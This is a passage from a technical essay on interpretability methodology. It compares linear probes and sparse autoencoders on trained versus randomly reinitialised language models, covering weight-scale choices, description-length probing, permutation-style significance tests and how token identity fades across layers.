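The information a linear probe can recover depends on what the earlier layers have computed, and a reinitialised model helps to show how much of that requires training. Marks's reset network was one such model. Other researchers have built theirs differently, which affects how a gap between the trained and random models can be interpreted.

### Five ways to randomise a model

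| Comparison model | What survives | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights from before training | The architecture and the initial size of the weights | What did training change in total? |
| Gaussian weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | The architecture and the trained size of the weights | Does the learned arrangement of the weights matter, or only their size? |
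| Shuffled weights | Every individual value, including extreme ones | The same, with extreme values ruled out as the explanation |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | What the model learned about each token in isolation | What do the trained layers add to the embeddings? |
| Trained model with a new random vector for every token occurrence | The learned weights, but no information about the tokens | Does the analysis give positive results even when the input tells it nothing? |

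The weights from before training are available for the Pythia models, but most developers don't publish theirs. These initial weights may also differ in magnitude from the trained ones, so part of a gap in probe performance between the two models may come from the growth of the weights during training. Gaussian weights matched in magnitude to each trained matrix remove that difference.

Shuffling preserves more than the mean and variance. In the usual layout, each row of a weight matrix holds the incoming weights of one unit, so shuffling along the last dimension leaves every unit with its own weights but attaches them to the wrong inputs. If all rows share one permutation P, the matrix W becomes WP, which has the same singular values as W because P only reorders coordinates. WP can therefore stretch and compress vectors by the same factors as W. Shuffling each row separately preserves only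 the row's values, and therefore its mean and length.

A model with fully random weights still gives each token a fixed vector. A probe can learn to recognise "Norway" in new text, but the vectors for "Norway" and "Sweden" are unrelated. Trained embeddings often place such words close together, so a model that keeps them and randomises the other weights is usually a harder baseline to beat. If every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, the probe can't recognise "Norway" when it appears again.

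*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further null models, including partly trained checkpoints and activations rotated by a random orthogonal matrix Q. Rotation is not a useful null for an ordinary linear probe. Since w·h = (Qw)·(Qh) and Qw has the same length as w, the probe can make the same predictions from the rotated activations with the same penalty on large weights. Rotation matters only for claims about individual dimensions of the residual stream.

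### The size of the random weights

An experimenter who draws new weights must decide how large they should be. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, showed how much depends on this. They took eight trained models from five architecture families, kept the input embeddings, and replaced the weights in the transformer blocks with random ones. The standard deviation of the random weights ranged from 0.005 to 1 over 156 runs. (The default in the widely used Hugging Face library is 0.02 for these architectures.)

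They ran every model on 96 long documents and computed two numbers for each document at each layer:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²) and d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here δ is the average activation vector of this document minus that of all other documents, and C is the covariance of the vectors within the document. A large u means that a document's vectors lie close together and far from those of other documents. d_C is the effective number of directions in which the vectors within a document vary. If they vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d_C is k.

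All eight trained models ended up near u = 1.1 and d_C = 117 in their later layers. Only 8 of the 156 untrained runs were mostly in that region. In 58 runs, mostly with small weights, the vectors within each document collapsed towards one another. In the other 90, mostly with large weights, the documents became hard to tell apart and the vectors varied in many directions.

Song and colleagues relate the two outcomes to known failures of attention in random transformers. With very small weights, all attention scores are close to zero, so each position receives nearly the same average of the preceding text. With very large weights, the softmax puts almost all the attention on a few arbitrary positions.

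This matters for probes because the two numbers are linked to what a linear readout can recover. The average cosine similarity between two token vectors from the same document is approximately

E = u / (√d_C + u)

and the accuracy of identifying a document from a single token's vector rises with E. For the typical trained model, E is 1.08/(10.8 + 1.08), or about 0.09. For a collapsed network with u = 50 and d_C = 10, it would be 0.94. In such a network, a probe for a property of the whole document might do well, while a probe for one particular token would have to find very small differences between nearly identical vectors. Large random weights could have the opposite effect. The same trained model could therefore show a large gap or a small one, depending on a setting that experimenters often leave at its default.

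Untrained models also vary more than trained ones. The eight trained models typically differed from their average by a factor of about 1.2, while untrained models with different architectures, randomised by the same method, differed by factors of 2 to 25. One random model is therefore a poor sample, and it makes sense to try several weight scales as well as several random seeds. Matching the scale of the trained weights, as shuffling does, avoids an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't guarantee that the random network preserves its input equally well.

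### Sparse autoencoders on random Pythia models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares most of these null models using sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative to probes that needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector using only a few of its very many units, called latents. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept.

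Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and could use 32 of them at a time. They did this for five variants of each model:

- the trained model
- the original weights from before training
- matched Gaussian weights throughout
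- matched Gaussian weights except in the embedding and unembedding matrices
- the trained model with a new random vector for every token occurrence, as a control

To score the latents, they sampled 100 from each autoencoder and gave a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, examples of text in which each latent was active. Llama wrote an explanation of what the latent responds to, then used it to judge whether tokens in new examples had been marked correctly. An AUROC of 0.5 means the explanation did not help.

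For Pythia-6.9b, the scores of the trained model and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised variants scored lower than the trained one, which agrees with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had found in single-layer transformers. The gap narrowed as the models grew. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones. By several measures, the matched Gaussian variants resembled the trained model more closely than the original initial weights did, which Heap and colleagues tentatively attribute to the size of the weights.

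The measure that did separate the models was the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens. If q_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ q_t log₂ q_t

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

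In Pythia-6.9b with fully random weights, a latent at layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". In the same model with its original initial weights, a latent at layer 12 responded to "trainers", whether the word meant shoes, simulators or people. In the trained model, a latent at layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic agencies.

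High entropy alone is not evidence of learning, since the control had the highest entropy. Its latents responded to many unrelated tokens, and Llama couldn't explain them. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate explanations. In the random models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its explanation scored.

Most of the high scores from random models are therefore correct, because a random network preserves token identity well enough for an autoencoder to find latents that respond to a particular token, such as "papers". But an accurate explanation of a latent doesn't show that the model has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score can't show whether autoencoders find more in trained models. The score is also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia-1b, autoencoders with only twice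 as many latents as dimensions reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar interpretability scores.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. This comparison concerns what the autoencoder learned, whereas Heap and colleagues tested what the language model learned.

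The latents in one of the "random" baselines still had considerable room to learn, because each latent's direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, it can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

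### Description length as an alternative to accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, objected that probe accuracy does not "substantially favour pretrained representations over randomly initialized ones". They proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block of t₁ labels without any compression, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

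L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on earlier blocks)

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block. With two possible labels, a label costs one bit at first. Once the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, it costs only 0.15 bits. If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, the cheap labels start early and the total is short.

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version in which they replaced all the weights above the embeddings with random orthonormal matrices. The results for the first layer above the embeddings, with code lengths in thousands of bits, were:

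| Task | Accuracy: embeddings | Random layer | Trained layer | Code length: embeddings | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
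| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

Much of the contrast between accuracy and code length comes from the scale on which accuracy is reported. For part of speech, the trained and random layers' accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7% look close, while their code lengths of 192 and 294 look far apart. The corresponding error rates are 2.2% and 4.3%, a ratio of almost 2, whereas the ratio of the code lengths is only 1.5. Over the six tasks, the error ratios range from 1.3 to 2.0 and the code-length ratios from 1.3 to 1.9, so comparing errors instead of accuracies would have shown a similar separation.

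Description length has a clearer advantage over accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's embeddings, a large probe learned the random tags with 96.3% accuracy and the real parts of speech with 93.7%. The random tags took 302 thousand bits to encode and the parts of speech took 173 thousand, because the probe had to learn the random tags word by word. Code lengths also stayed stable when Voita and Titov changed the probe's size or random seed, while the ranking of layers by accuracy sometimes changed from one seed to the next.

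The table also shows that a random layer above trained embeddings raised accuracy on all six tasks, by more than nine points for dependencies. The random layer helps because it mixes in information from neighbouring words. A probe's success above the embedding layer is therefore no evidence that the model learned to use context.

### A significance test with 100 random models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) proposes that researchers keep the usual score but change what they compare it with. Its first example uses a BERT with fully random weights and 300 IMDb film reviews. Some of the model's activation patterns correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment with accuracy well above chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but it doesn't help with the probe, whose accuracy is ordinary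 for a random network.

The remedy is to train the same probe on B random models and calculate

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained model's score would be another draw from the same distribution as the reinitialised models' scores. It would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores, so the formula counts it in both the numerator and the denominator.

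With B = 100 random models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, however far ahead the trained model is. If four random models do at least as well as the trained one, p is 5/101, just under 0.05. Testing many layers requires more random models. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which is unreachable with fewer than 239 random models.

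The authors applied the test, with B = 100, to three tasks. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 IMDb sentences. At every layer, the trained model beat random guessing with a large effect size but did not differ significantly from the random models. At a threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random models did as well as the trained one at each layer. The effect size relative to the random models did rise in the later layers. With 768 weights and only 900 training sentences in each fold, the probe could fit almost any labelling, so a larger dataset might well reveal a difference.

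For part of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random models.

The third task used Pythia-160m instead of BERT, with random blocks and trained embeddings. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations at their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, about 100 standard deviations above guessing. Random blocks reduced the explained variance to about 38% by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference reached about 25 standard deviations in the final layers.

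An effect of 25 standard deviations can correspond to a small difference in R², because the unit is the spread among random models. If their R² values had a standard deviation of only 0.002, a difference of 0.05 would be enough. The first comparison shows that most of the geographic information the probe could read was already in the embeddings, and the second shows that the trained layers added a real but modest amount. It is best to report the raw difference along with the effect size and the p-value.

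The p-value accounts only for variation in the random weights. All 100 models receive the same sentences, so the test can't show whether the result would hold for other sentences. The p-value also depends on the choice of null model. A hundred random models with badly scaled weights would give a very low p-value because the baseline would be too easy to beat.

### Clear gaps in 2026

Gaps between trained and reinitialised models are larger for tasks that token identity alone can't solve. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) studied semantic roles, which specify who did what to whom. An embedding table gives the same set of vectors for "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", so identifying which one did the biting requires combining the words with their order.

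They trained four small language models on Wikipedia text, then gave them a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence. A linear probe had to mark where the answer starts and ends. F1 measures the overlap between its answer and the correct one:

| Parameters in the transformer blocks | Random blocks | Trained blocks, frozen | All weights trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
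| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Pretraining the blocks added 12 to 19 points. The random models hardly improved with size.

Unlike in ordinary probing, Griffiths and Musolesi also trained the token embeddings on the task, in both the random and the frozen condition. The comparison is fair because both conditions had the same trainable parts. But the embeddings could adapt to the frozen blocks, so the gap doesn't only measure what was already readable. In a stricter version, they trained only the probe and the embedding of the token that separates the question from the sentence. The advantage of the pretrained blocks was statistically significant only for the two larger models in this version.

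The second case concerns single dimensions of the residual stream. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested whether the sign of one activation, positive or negative, can indicate that a token belongs to a concept such as animals or professions. They used 175 concepts with 50 example tokens each, and ran every token through the model on its own. The score of a dimension is

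0.5 + |p⁺ − p⁻| / 2

where p⁺ is the share of the concept's tokens for which the activation is positive, and p⁻ is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. They counted a concept as detectable if its best dimension scored at least 0.75.

| Model | Average best score, random weights | Detectable concepts | Average best score, trained | Detectable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0 of 175 | 0.874 | 175 of 175 |
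| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0 of 175 | 0.877 | 175 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 11 of 175 | 0.854 | 168 of 171 |

(In their direct comparison with random models, Nalagatla and colleagues give lower trained scores, from 0.76 to 0.84. The gap is clear with either set.)

Chance level here is above 0.5, because the best of thousands of dimensions will score well by luck. If signs were coin flips, p⁺ would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/50), or 0.07, and the best of Qwen's 2,560 dimensions would score about 0.63. Nalagatla and colleagues drew random sets of tokens in the trained models and found a 95th percentile between 0.63 and 0.65. The random Qwen and Gemma models are therefore at chance. The random Mistral model is slightly above chance, but Nalagatla and colleagues used only one random seed, and the only feature their unlabelled search found in that model grouped unrelated tokens such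 as "widely" and "itched".

The random models' failure is unsurprising, because token numbers are arbitrary and a model has to learn to group "dog" with "horse". The comparison also tests two claims at once, that training made the concepts readable and that it aligned them with individual dimensions. Rotating the trained model's activations would test the second claim separately, since rotation keeps every concept linearly readable but removes any special role of the original dimensions.

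### What a small gap can hide

The gap between a trained model and a reinitialised one can be small because the input already makes the property easy to predict. An untrained network can pass that information on, which leaves the trained model little room to do better, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned little about the property. *The Dead Salmons* makes this point about part of speech. The layers that did not beat the random models still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it can be read from the tokens and survives random layers.

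Average accuracy can also hide a large difference on the harder cases. Suppose 80% of film reviews contain an obvious word such as "excellent" or "awful". A probe on a random model could learn to recognise these words, classify those reviews correctly and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. If a trained model represents sentiment well enough for a probe to reach 94% accuracy on both kinds of review, the overall gap is 4 points, but the gap on reviews without an obvious word is 44 points. Experimenters who suspect this can score those reviews separately, or keep some of the obvious words out of the probe's training data.

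The gap can even be negative. When Voita and Titov calculated description length with a second method, ELMo's trained second layer did slightly worse on coreference than the random one. A trained layer may discard or rearrange information that isn't useful for its training objective at that point, whereas a random layer hasn't been trained to favour any kind of information. A model can therefore score below its random counterpart even if it has learned a lot.

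### What a large gap can hide

A large gap also doesn't show that the model has a dedicated representation of the property, because training may make features easier to read in general, including many the model doesn't use. The commenter who considered the reset network a poor test raised this objection. On that view, the reset network's failure on one XOR is weak evidence about that XOR in particular.

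Two results already described support the objection. Logistic regression was 13 points more accurate on Li, Cotterell and Sachan's random word tags with the trained GPT-2 than with the random one, although GPT-2 can't have learned those tags during training. The other result concerns has_alice XOR has_not, which was also supposed to be meaningless. If training makes it easier for a probe to read, then a similar gap between trained and random models for truth is weaker evidence of a dedicated truth feature than it first appears.

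One way to correct for this is to measure the gap on arbitrary labels as well, and subtract it:

(trained − random, real labels) − (trained − random, arbitrary labels)

After rearranging, this equals the selectivity on the trained model minus the selectivity on the random one. The correction requires a suitable set of arbitrary labels, and it works only if these are about as difficult as the real ones and neither score is close to 100%. For a property of whole statements, an experimenter could use many meaningless combinations of features and check whether the real property stands out among them.

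A large gap can also come from a null model that destroys too much information about the input. Random weights can make either documents or tokens hard to tell apart, as in Song and colleagues' untrained networks, and probes for many properties will then fail. A simple check is whether a probe can still read something the random model should preserve, such as the identity of the token at the probe's position. Marks's reset network passed a harder version of this check in the city experiment, where a probe at the full stop could still read the name at the start, so its failure on truth can't be due to a complete loss of the input.

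Partly trained checkpoints offer a more demanding comparison. Song and colleagues followed Pythia-1.4B through its 143,000 training steps. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of its later-layer states in the region typical of trained models rose from almost zero to the vast majority. A checkpoint from step 1,000 has completed less than 1% of the training, but its vectors are already spread out like those of a trained model. If a probe for truth failed at that checkpoint and succeeded at the end of training, the general spread of the activations could not explain the difference. Other general improvements later in training still could, so it would also help to probe for arbitrary labels at both checkpoints.

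## Token identity at different positions and layers

In the city experiment, a probe at the final full stop of the reset network could still recover the name at the start of the sentence. In the later run with generated text, Marks found that a model, probably the same scrambled one, did badly on a word only one token before the probe. How well token identity survives in an untrained network depends on how information about the token reaches the probe's position and what other information arrives with it.

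### Two routes to the probe

The token at the probe's own position enters the residual stream through its embedding, so the difference between "banana" and "shed" is fully present from the start, whatever the weights are. A random network's updates can obscure this difference only if they vary a lot from text to text in the same directions.

Information about an earlier token reaches a later position only through attention, so the strength of that information depends on the attention weights. Training can make these weights very uneven. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found three attention heads in Gemma-3-27B that, at a line break, put between 95% and 99% of their attention on the last word before it. In an untrained transformer with small weights, attention is almost even, so each of 50 positions gets about 1/50 of it.

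### What one fiftieth of an average can carry

Suppose a text of 50 tokens ends in "true banana" or one of the three other combinations, and the first 48 tokens are ordinary prose. An attention layer with uniform weights writes this vector at the last position:

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₅₀) / 50

Replacing "true" with "false" changes the average by (v_false − v_true)/50. A linear probe can undo the division by using weights 50 times as large, but the other 48 tokens differ in every text and also move the average, which makes the two words harder to tell apart.

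To see how much this matters, assume that the value vectors of different tokens are independent and vary equally in D directions, with standard deviation s in each. The distance between two of them is then about s√(2D), so the change from "true" to "false" moves the average by s√(2D)/50. Along the same line, the 48 other tokens scatter the average with a standard deviation of s√48/50. The ratio of the two is

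√(2D/48)

and the fiftieths cancel. With normally distributed scatter, the best possible accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below half this ratio:

| Directions D | 48 varied tokens | 100 varied tokens | 1,000 varied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 62% | 54% |
| 100 | 85% | 76% | 59% |
| 500 | 99% | 94% | 69% |
| 5,120 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

These are upper limits, because a real probe must learn the right direction from a finite number of texts. With 8,000 training texts and 5,121 parameters, as Marks probably had, it would score below them. But the table shows that dilution over 100 tokens can explain a poor score for has_true only if the token vectors vary mainly in a hundred or so directions, not if they spread evenly over thousands.

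Trained attention makes the task easy even in the worst row (D = 20, 48 varied tokens). If one head gives half its weight to "true" and spreads the rest evenly, the ratio rises from 0.9 to about 45.

Depth also matters, and in a random transformer it favours the start of the text. With uniform attention, position j receives 1/j of every token up to and including itself. A second layer then averages over those positions, so the token at position k reaches the last of n positions by this two-step path with a weight of

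(1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

For n = 50, this is 0.09 for the first token and 0.0008 for the 49th, while the direct path gives both 0.02. Extra layers in an untrained network can therefore strengthen the signal from a name at the start of a sentence, but they add almost nothing to the signal from a word one place before the probe. This is another possible reason why the reset network kept "Alice" but may have lost "true", although the gain depends on how strongly the random matrices amplify what passes through them.

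Random networks also make the vectors of different texts more similar. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained models sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token each model ranked first. In one untrained GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, the same token came first for 5.2% of sequences of 64 tokens and 10.2% of sequences of 1,024, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. They trace this to the feed-forward layers, whose asymmetric activation function moves the vectors of all texts in a shared direction, and to attention, which averages within each text. In a small untrained LLaMA-2, the most common prediction never exceeded 0.09%, so the reset network may be much less affected. A shared direction does little harm to a linear probe, whose bias can cancel it, unless a penalty on large weights keeps the probe from magnifying the small differences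 that remain.

"Banana" and "shed" avoid all of this because they stand at the last position.

### Untrained LSTMs and neighbouring words

The first detailed comparison of trained and untrained networks on token identity used LSTMs, the networks that dominated language processing before transformers. An LSTM has no attention. It reads a text word by word and updates a memory vector at each step. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, wanted to know which training task teaches such a network the most grammar. They trained LSTMs on four tasks:

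- language modelling
- translation from English to German
- skip-thought, in which the network predicts the next sentence from the current one
- autoencoding, in which it reproduces its input

Most of the networks had two layers and read each sentence in both directions, with 500 dimensions per direction. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences (5 million for translation). The untrained baseline had random weights between −0.1 and 0.1 and biases of zero.

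Zhang and Bowman's probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, and supertagging, which has 1,327 finer tags that specify how a word combines with its neighbours. Both tasks used about 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal. They also trained the probes on 10% and 1% of the training sentences. The table compares the first layer of the untrained network with that of the two-way language model trained on 63 million sentences. The word baseline gives each word the tag it has most often in the probe's training data.

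| Task | Probe data | Word baseline | Untrained | Language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 7.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

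The untrained network came close to the trained one when the probe was trained on all the data, but fell below the word baseline on both tasks when the probe was trained on 1% of it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering the neighbouring words from the untrained network's state and memorising the tags that go with each combination of words, which takes many examples.

To test this, they trained probes to predict a word from the state at another time step. For example, in "I love NLP", a probe with a shift of −2 must recover "I" from the state at "NLP". The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the data. Every trained network did worse than the untrained ones. The first layer was better for immediate neighbours, and the second tended to be better for more distant words. Untrained networks with up to four layers showed the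 same pattern. Their accuracy peaked sharply around the current word in the lower layers and was more evenly spread in the upper ones.

The trained networks tagged better than the untrained ones even though nearby words were harder to recover from their states, so recovering those words can't explain their advantage. Recovering nearby words can still explain much of the absolute score for both trained and untrained networks.

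An untrained network gives "sofa" and "couch" unrelated vectors, which is ideal for a probe that predicts the exact word. A network trained to predict text benefits from giving them similar vectors, because similar words tend to follow them. This makes it harder to decode which of the two words is present but easier to decode that it is a noun. Losing token identity can therefore be a sign of learning, but only if something else becomes easier to decode at the same time, because a network whose vectors have collapsed also loses token identity.

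Preserving the input doesn't help with grammar either. The autoencoders learned to reproduce their input almost perfectly, but the best one trained on 63 million sentences reached only 91.8% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, lower than the untrained network.

Two details limit how far these results apply to LLaMA. First, a left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences scored 84.9% on supertags, slightly below the untrained two-way network, which also had access to the words to the right. The untrained model must therefore have access to the same words as the trained one. Second, the gates that control how much memory an LSTM keeps at each step are sigmoid functions, and in an untrained LSTM their inputs are small, so the gates stay close to one half. A word k steps back then keeps a weight of about 1/2^k, or 50% after one step and 3% after five. This makes nearby words easy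 to recover from an untrained LSTM, whereas an untrained transformer has no such bias toward adjacent words.

### Reading a subject from other words

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, studied what information each word's vector contains about the other words in the sentence. They generated five-word sentences, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", and trained a separate probe at each position. They tested the final layers of BERT and GPT (an early OpenAI transformer that reads left to right) and the second layer of ELMo. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences.

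The controls fit the two routes well. Probes on GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, performed at chance everywhere except on the target word, as expected. This showed that no other word in the sentence revealed the answer. Probes on GPT also performed as expected, at chance to the left of the target, because GPT's attention mask hides later words.

The probes classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly from the later words in GPT and from most positions in BERT and ELMo. When the probe had to pick the subject noun from 30 candidates, its accuracy was far above chance (3.3%) but well below 100%. In BERT and GPT, information about the noun's identity was spread fairly evenly over the positions the model could use, and the probe identified the noun better from GPT's vector for the second "the" than from its vector for the noun itself. In ELMo, an LSTM,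 accuracy fell quickly with distance from the noun and the verb.

Klafka and Ettinger conclude that the models encode general features of nearby words more strongly than the words themselves. The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because choosing one of 30 nouns takes 4.9 bits of information, while choosing between singular and plural takes one. With 4,000 training sentences, each noun would have only about 130 examples. They also didn't compare the results with those from an untrained model.

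Newer models retain enough information at the end of a short sentence to identify its words. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used sentences like "the actor will see the chef." with 77 occupations and five verbs. Linear probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the last-layer vector at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

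This task asks for more than the presence of a word. A uniform average of the token vectors is the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". A probe on that average could learn that both occupations occur, but could only guess which was the subject. Success therefore requires the model to store the word together with its role or position, which makes the task harder for an untrained network than detecting "Alice". Zhang and McCoy propose that the vectors have the form

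h = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i

after a linear map, where f_i represents a word, r_i its role, and ⊗ combines each number in one vector with each number in the other. If the role vectors are linearly independent, multiplying by a suitable vector isolates the word in one role and removes the others. Models of this form explained over 60% of the variance in the full-stop vectors, so a good deal of the variation doesn't fit, or doesn't concern these three words.

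### Identity fades with depth

The embedding supplies information about a token's identity, which later layers at that token's position can only preserve or reduce. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested how long this information lasts in BERT. They learned a map from each layer's vectors back to the input vectors and checked whether the nearest input vector in the same sentence was the right one. Tokens remained largely identifiable, though less so in later layers. Choosing among the tokens in a sentence, 58 on average, is much easier than identifying a token among the whole vocabulary.

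In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the most extensive recent survey, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages. They predicted each word's lemma (its dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Linear probes identified the lemma with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers, and accuracy fell steadily with depth. The decline was steepest in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from about 90% to 30%, and mild in Pythia-6.9B. For inflection, accuracy in English stayed between 90% and 100% at every layer.

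In training checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, probe accuracy on lemmas peaked early and then slowly declined, while inflection could still be decoded. Like the LSTMs studied earlier, transformers seem to lose some information about the exact word during training.

It is less clear whether the lemma disappears from the later layers or is only encoded nonlinearly. Li and Subramani report in one place that small nonlinear probes do better than linear ones on lemmas, and in another that linear probes do better by 20 to 50 percentage points. A nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units that must choose among thousands of lemmas is a poor test in any case. In the abstract of the version they published in 2026, they say only that lexical identity weakens with depth.

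They also found almost no selectivity for lemmas and concluded that the models memorise them. But the control task suits lemmas no better than it suits token identity, since a lemma also depends mostly on the word itself. We would therefore expect selectivity near zero however the model stores lemmas. The control task does suit inflection, where selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6.

### Erasure at the ends of words

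The decline varies between tokens. Tokenisers split less common words into pieces. LLaMA-2's, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means much by itself, so the model has to assemble the word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to the pieces in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

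One study trained linear probes at every layer on 428,000 tokens of general text. Each probe took the vector at one position and predicted the token there, one of the three before it, or the next one. The prediction could be any token in the vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Llama-2-7b. On ordinary text, accuracy for current and previous tokens fell gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rose.

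At the last token of a multi-token word or name, probe accuracy fell much more sharply in the early layers, both for the current token and for the ones before it. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes could no longer identify either token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

Two findings count against the explanation that the probes saw too few names in training. The probes didn't show the same drop at the first and middle tokens of names, and names were about as rare in the training text as the other sequences. The probes were trained on tokens of every kind, so if the model stores the pieces in a different format at the ends of words, a probe trained only on those positions might still find them.

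Feucht and colleagues then tried to use erasure to find which sequences a model treats as units. They scored each sequence by how much the probes' confidence in its tokens fell between layers 1 and 9. In Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names. The figure for Llama-3-8b was only 5%, though some of the other sequences were plausible units, such as "gold medalists". The method also missed the vast majority of multi-token words in both models, so erasure, though clear on average, is not a reliable guide to any single word.

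When the subject of a prompt was a single token, these probes identified the previous token from Llama-2-7b's vector there almost 100% of the time. The prompts were short templates, which probably helped, but has_true only requires choosing between "true" and "false", which is far easier than choosing from 32,000 tokens. LLaMA-2-13B, a larger model from the same family, should therefore have little trouble with has_true, which makes it more likely that Marks's remark about a poor score referred to the reset network. This inference is weaker if the tokeniser splits "banana", because the probe then sits at the end of a multi-token word, where the model may be erasing information about earlier tokens.

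### Tokens that come later

A probe can also look for tokens that the model hasn't produced yet. These have no embedding in the input, so the probe can only succeed by using what the earlier text implies about them. *Future Lens* (2023) used linear models to predict tokens several places ahead from a single vector, and transplanted vectors into unrelated texts to see whether the same tokens followed.

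Ma and Rui repeated the linear test with a simple baseline. They had each model continue 1,200 passages of general text and trained probes to predict the token k places ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five choices. The baseline was a unigram model, which ignores the activations and always predicts the most frequent tokens. This baseline is essential with a top-five score. If the five most common tokens made up 20% of the text, for example, always predicting them would give 20% accuracy.

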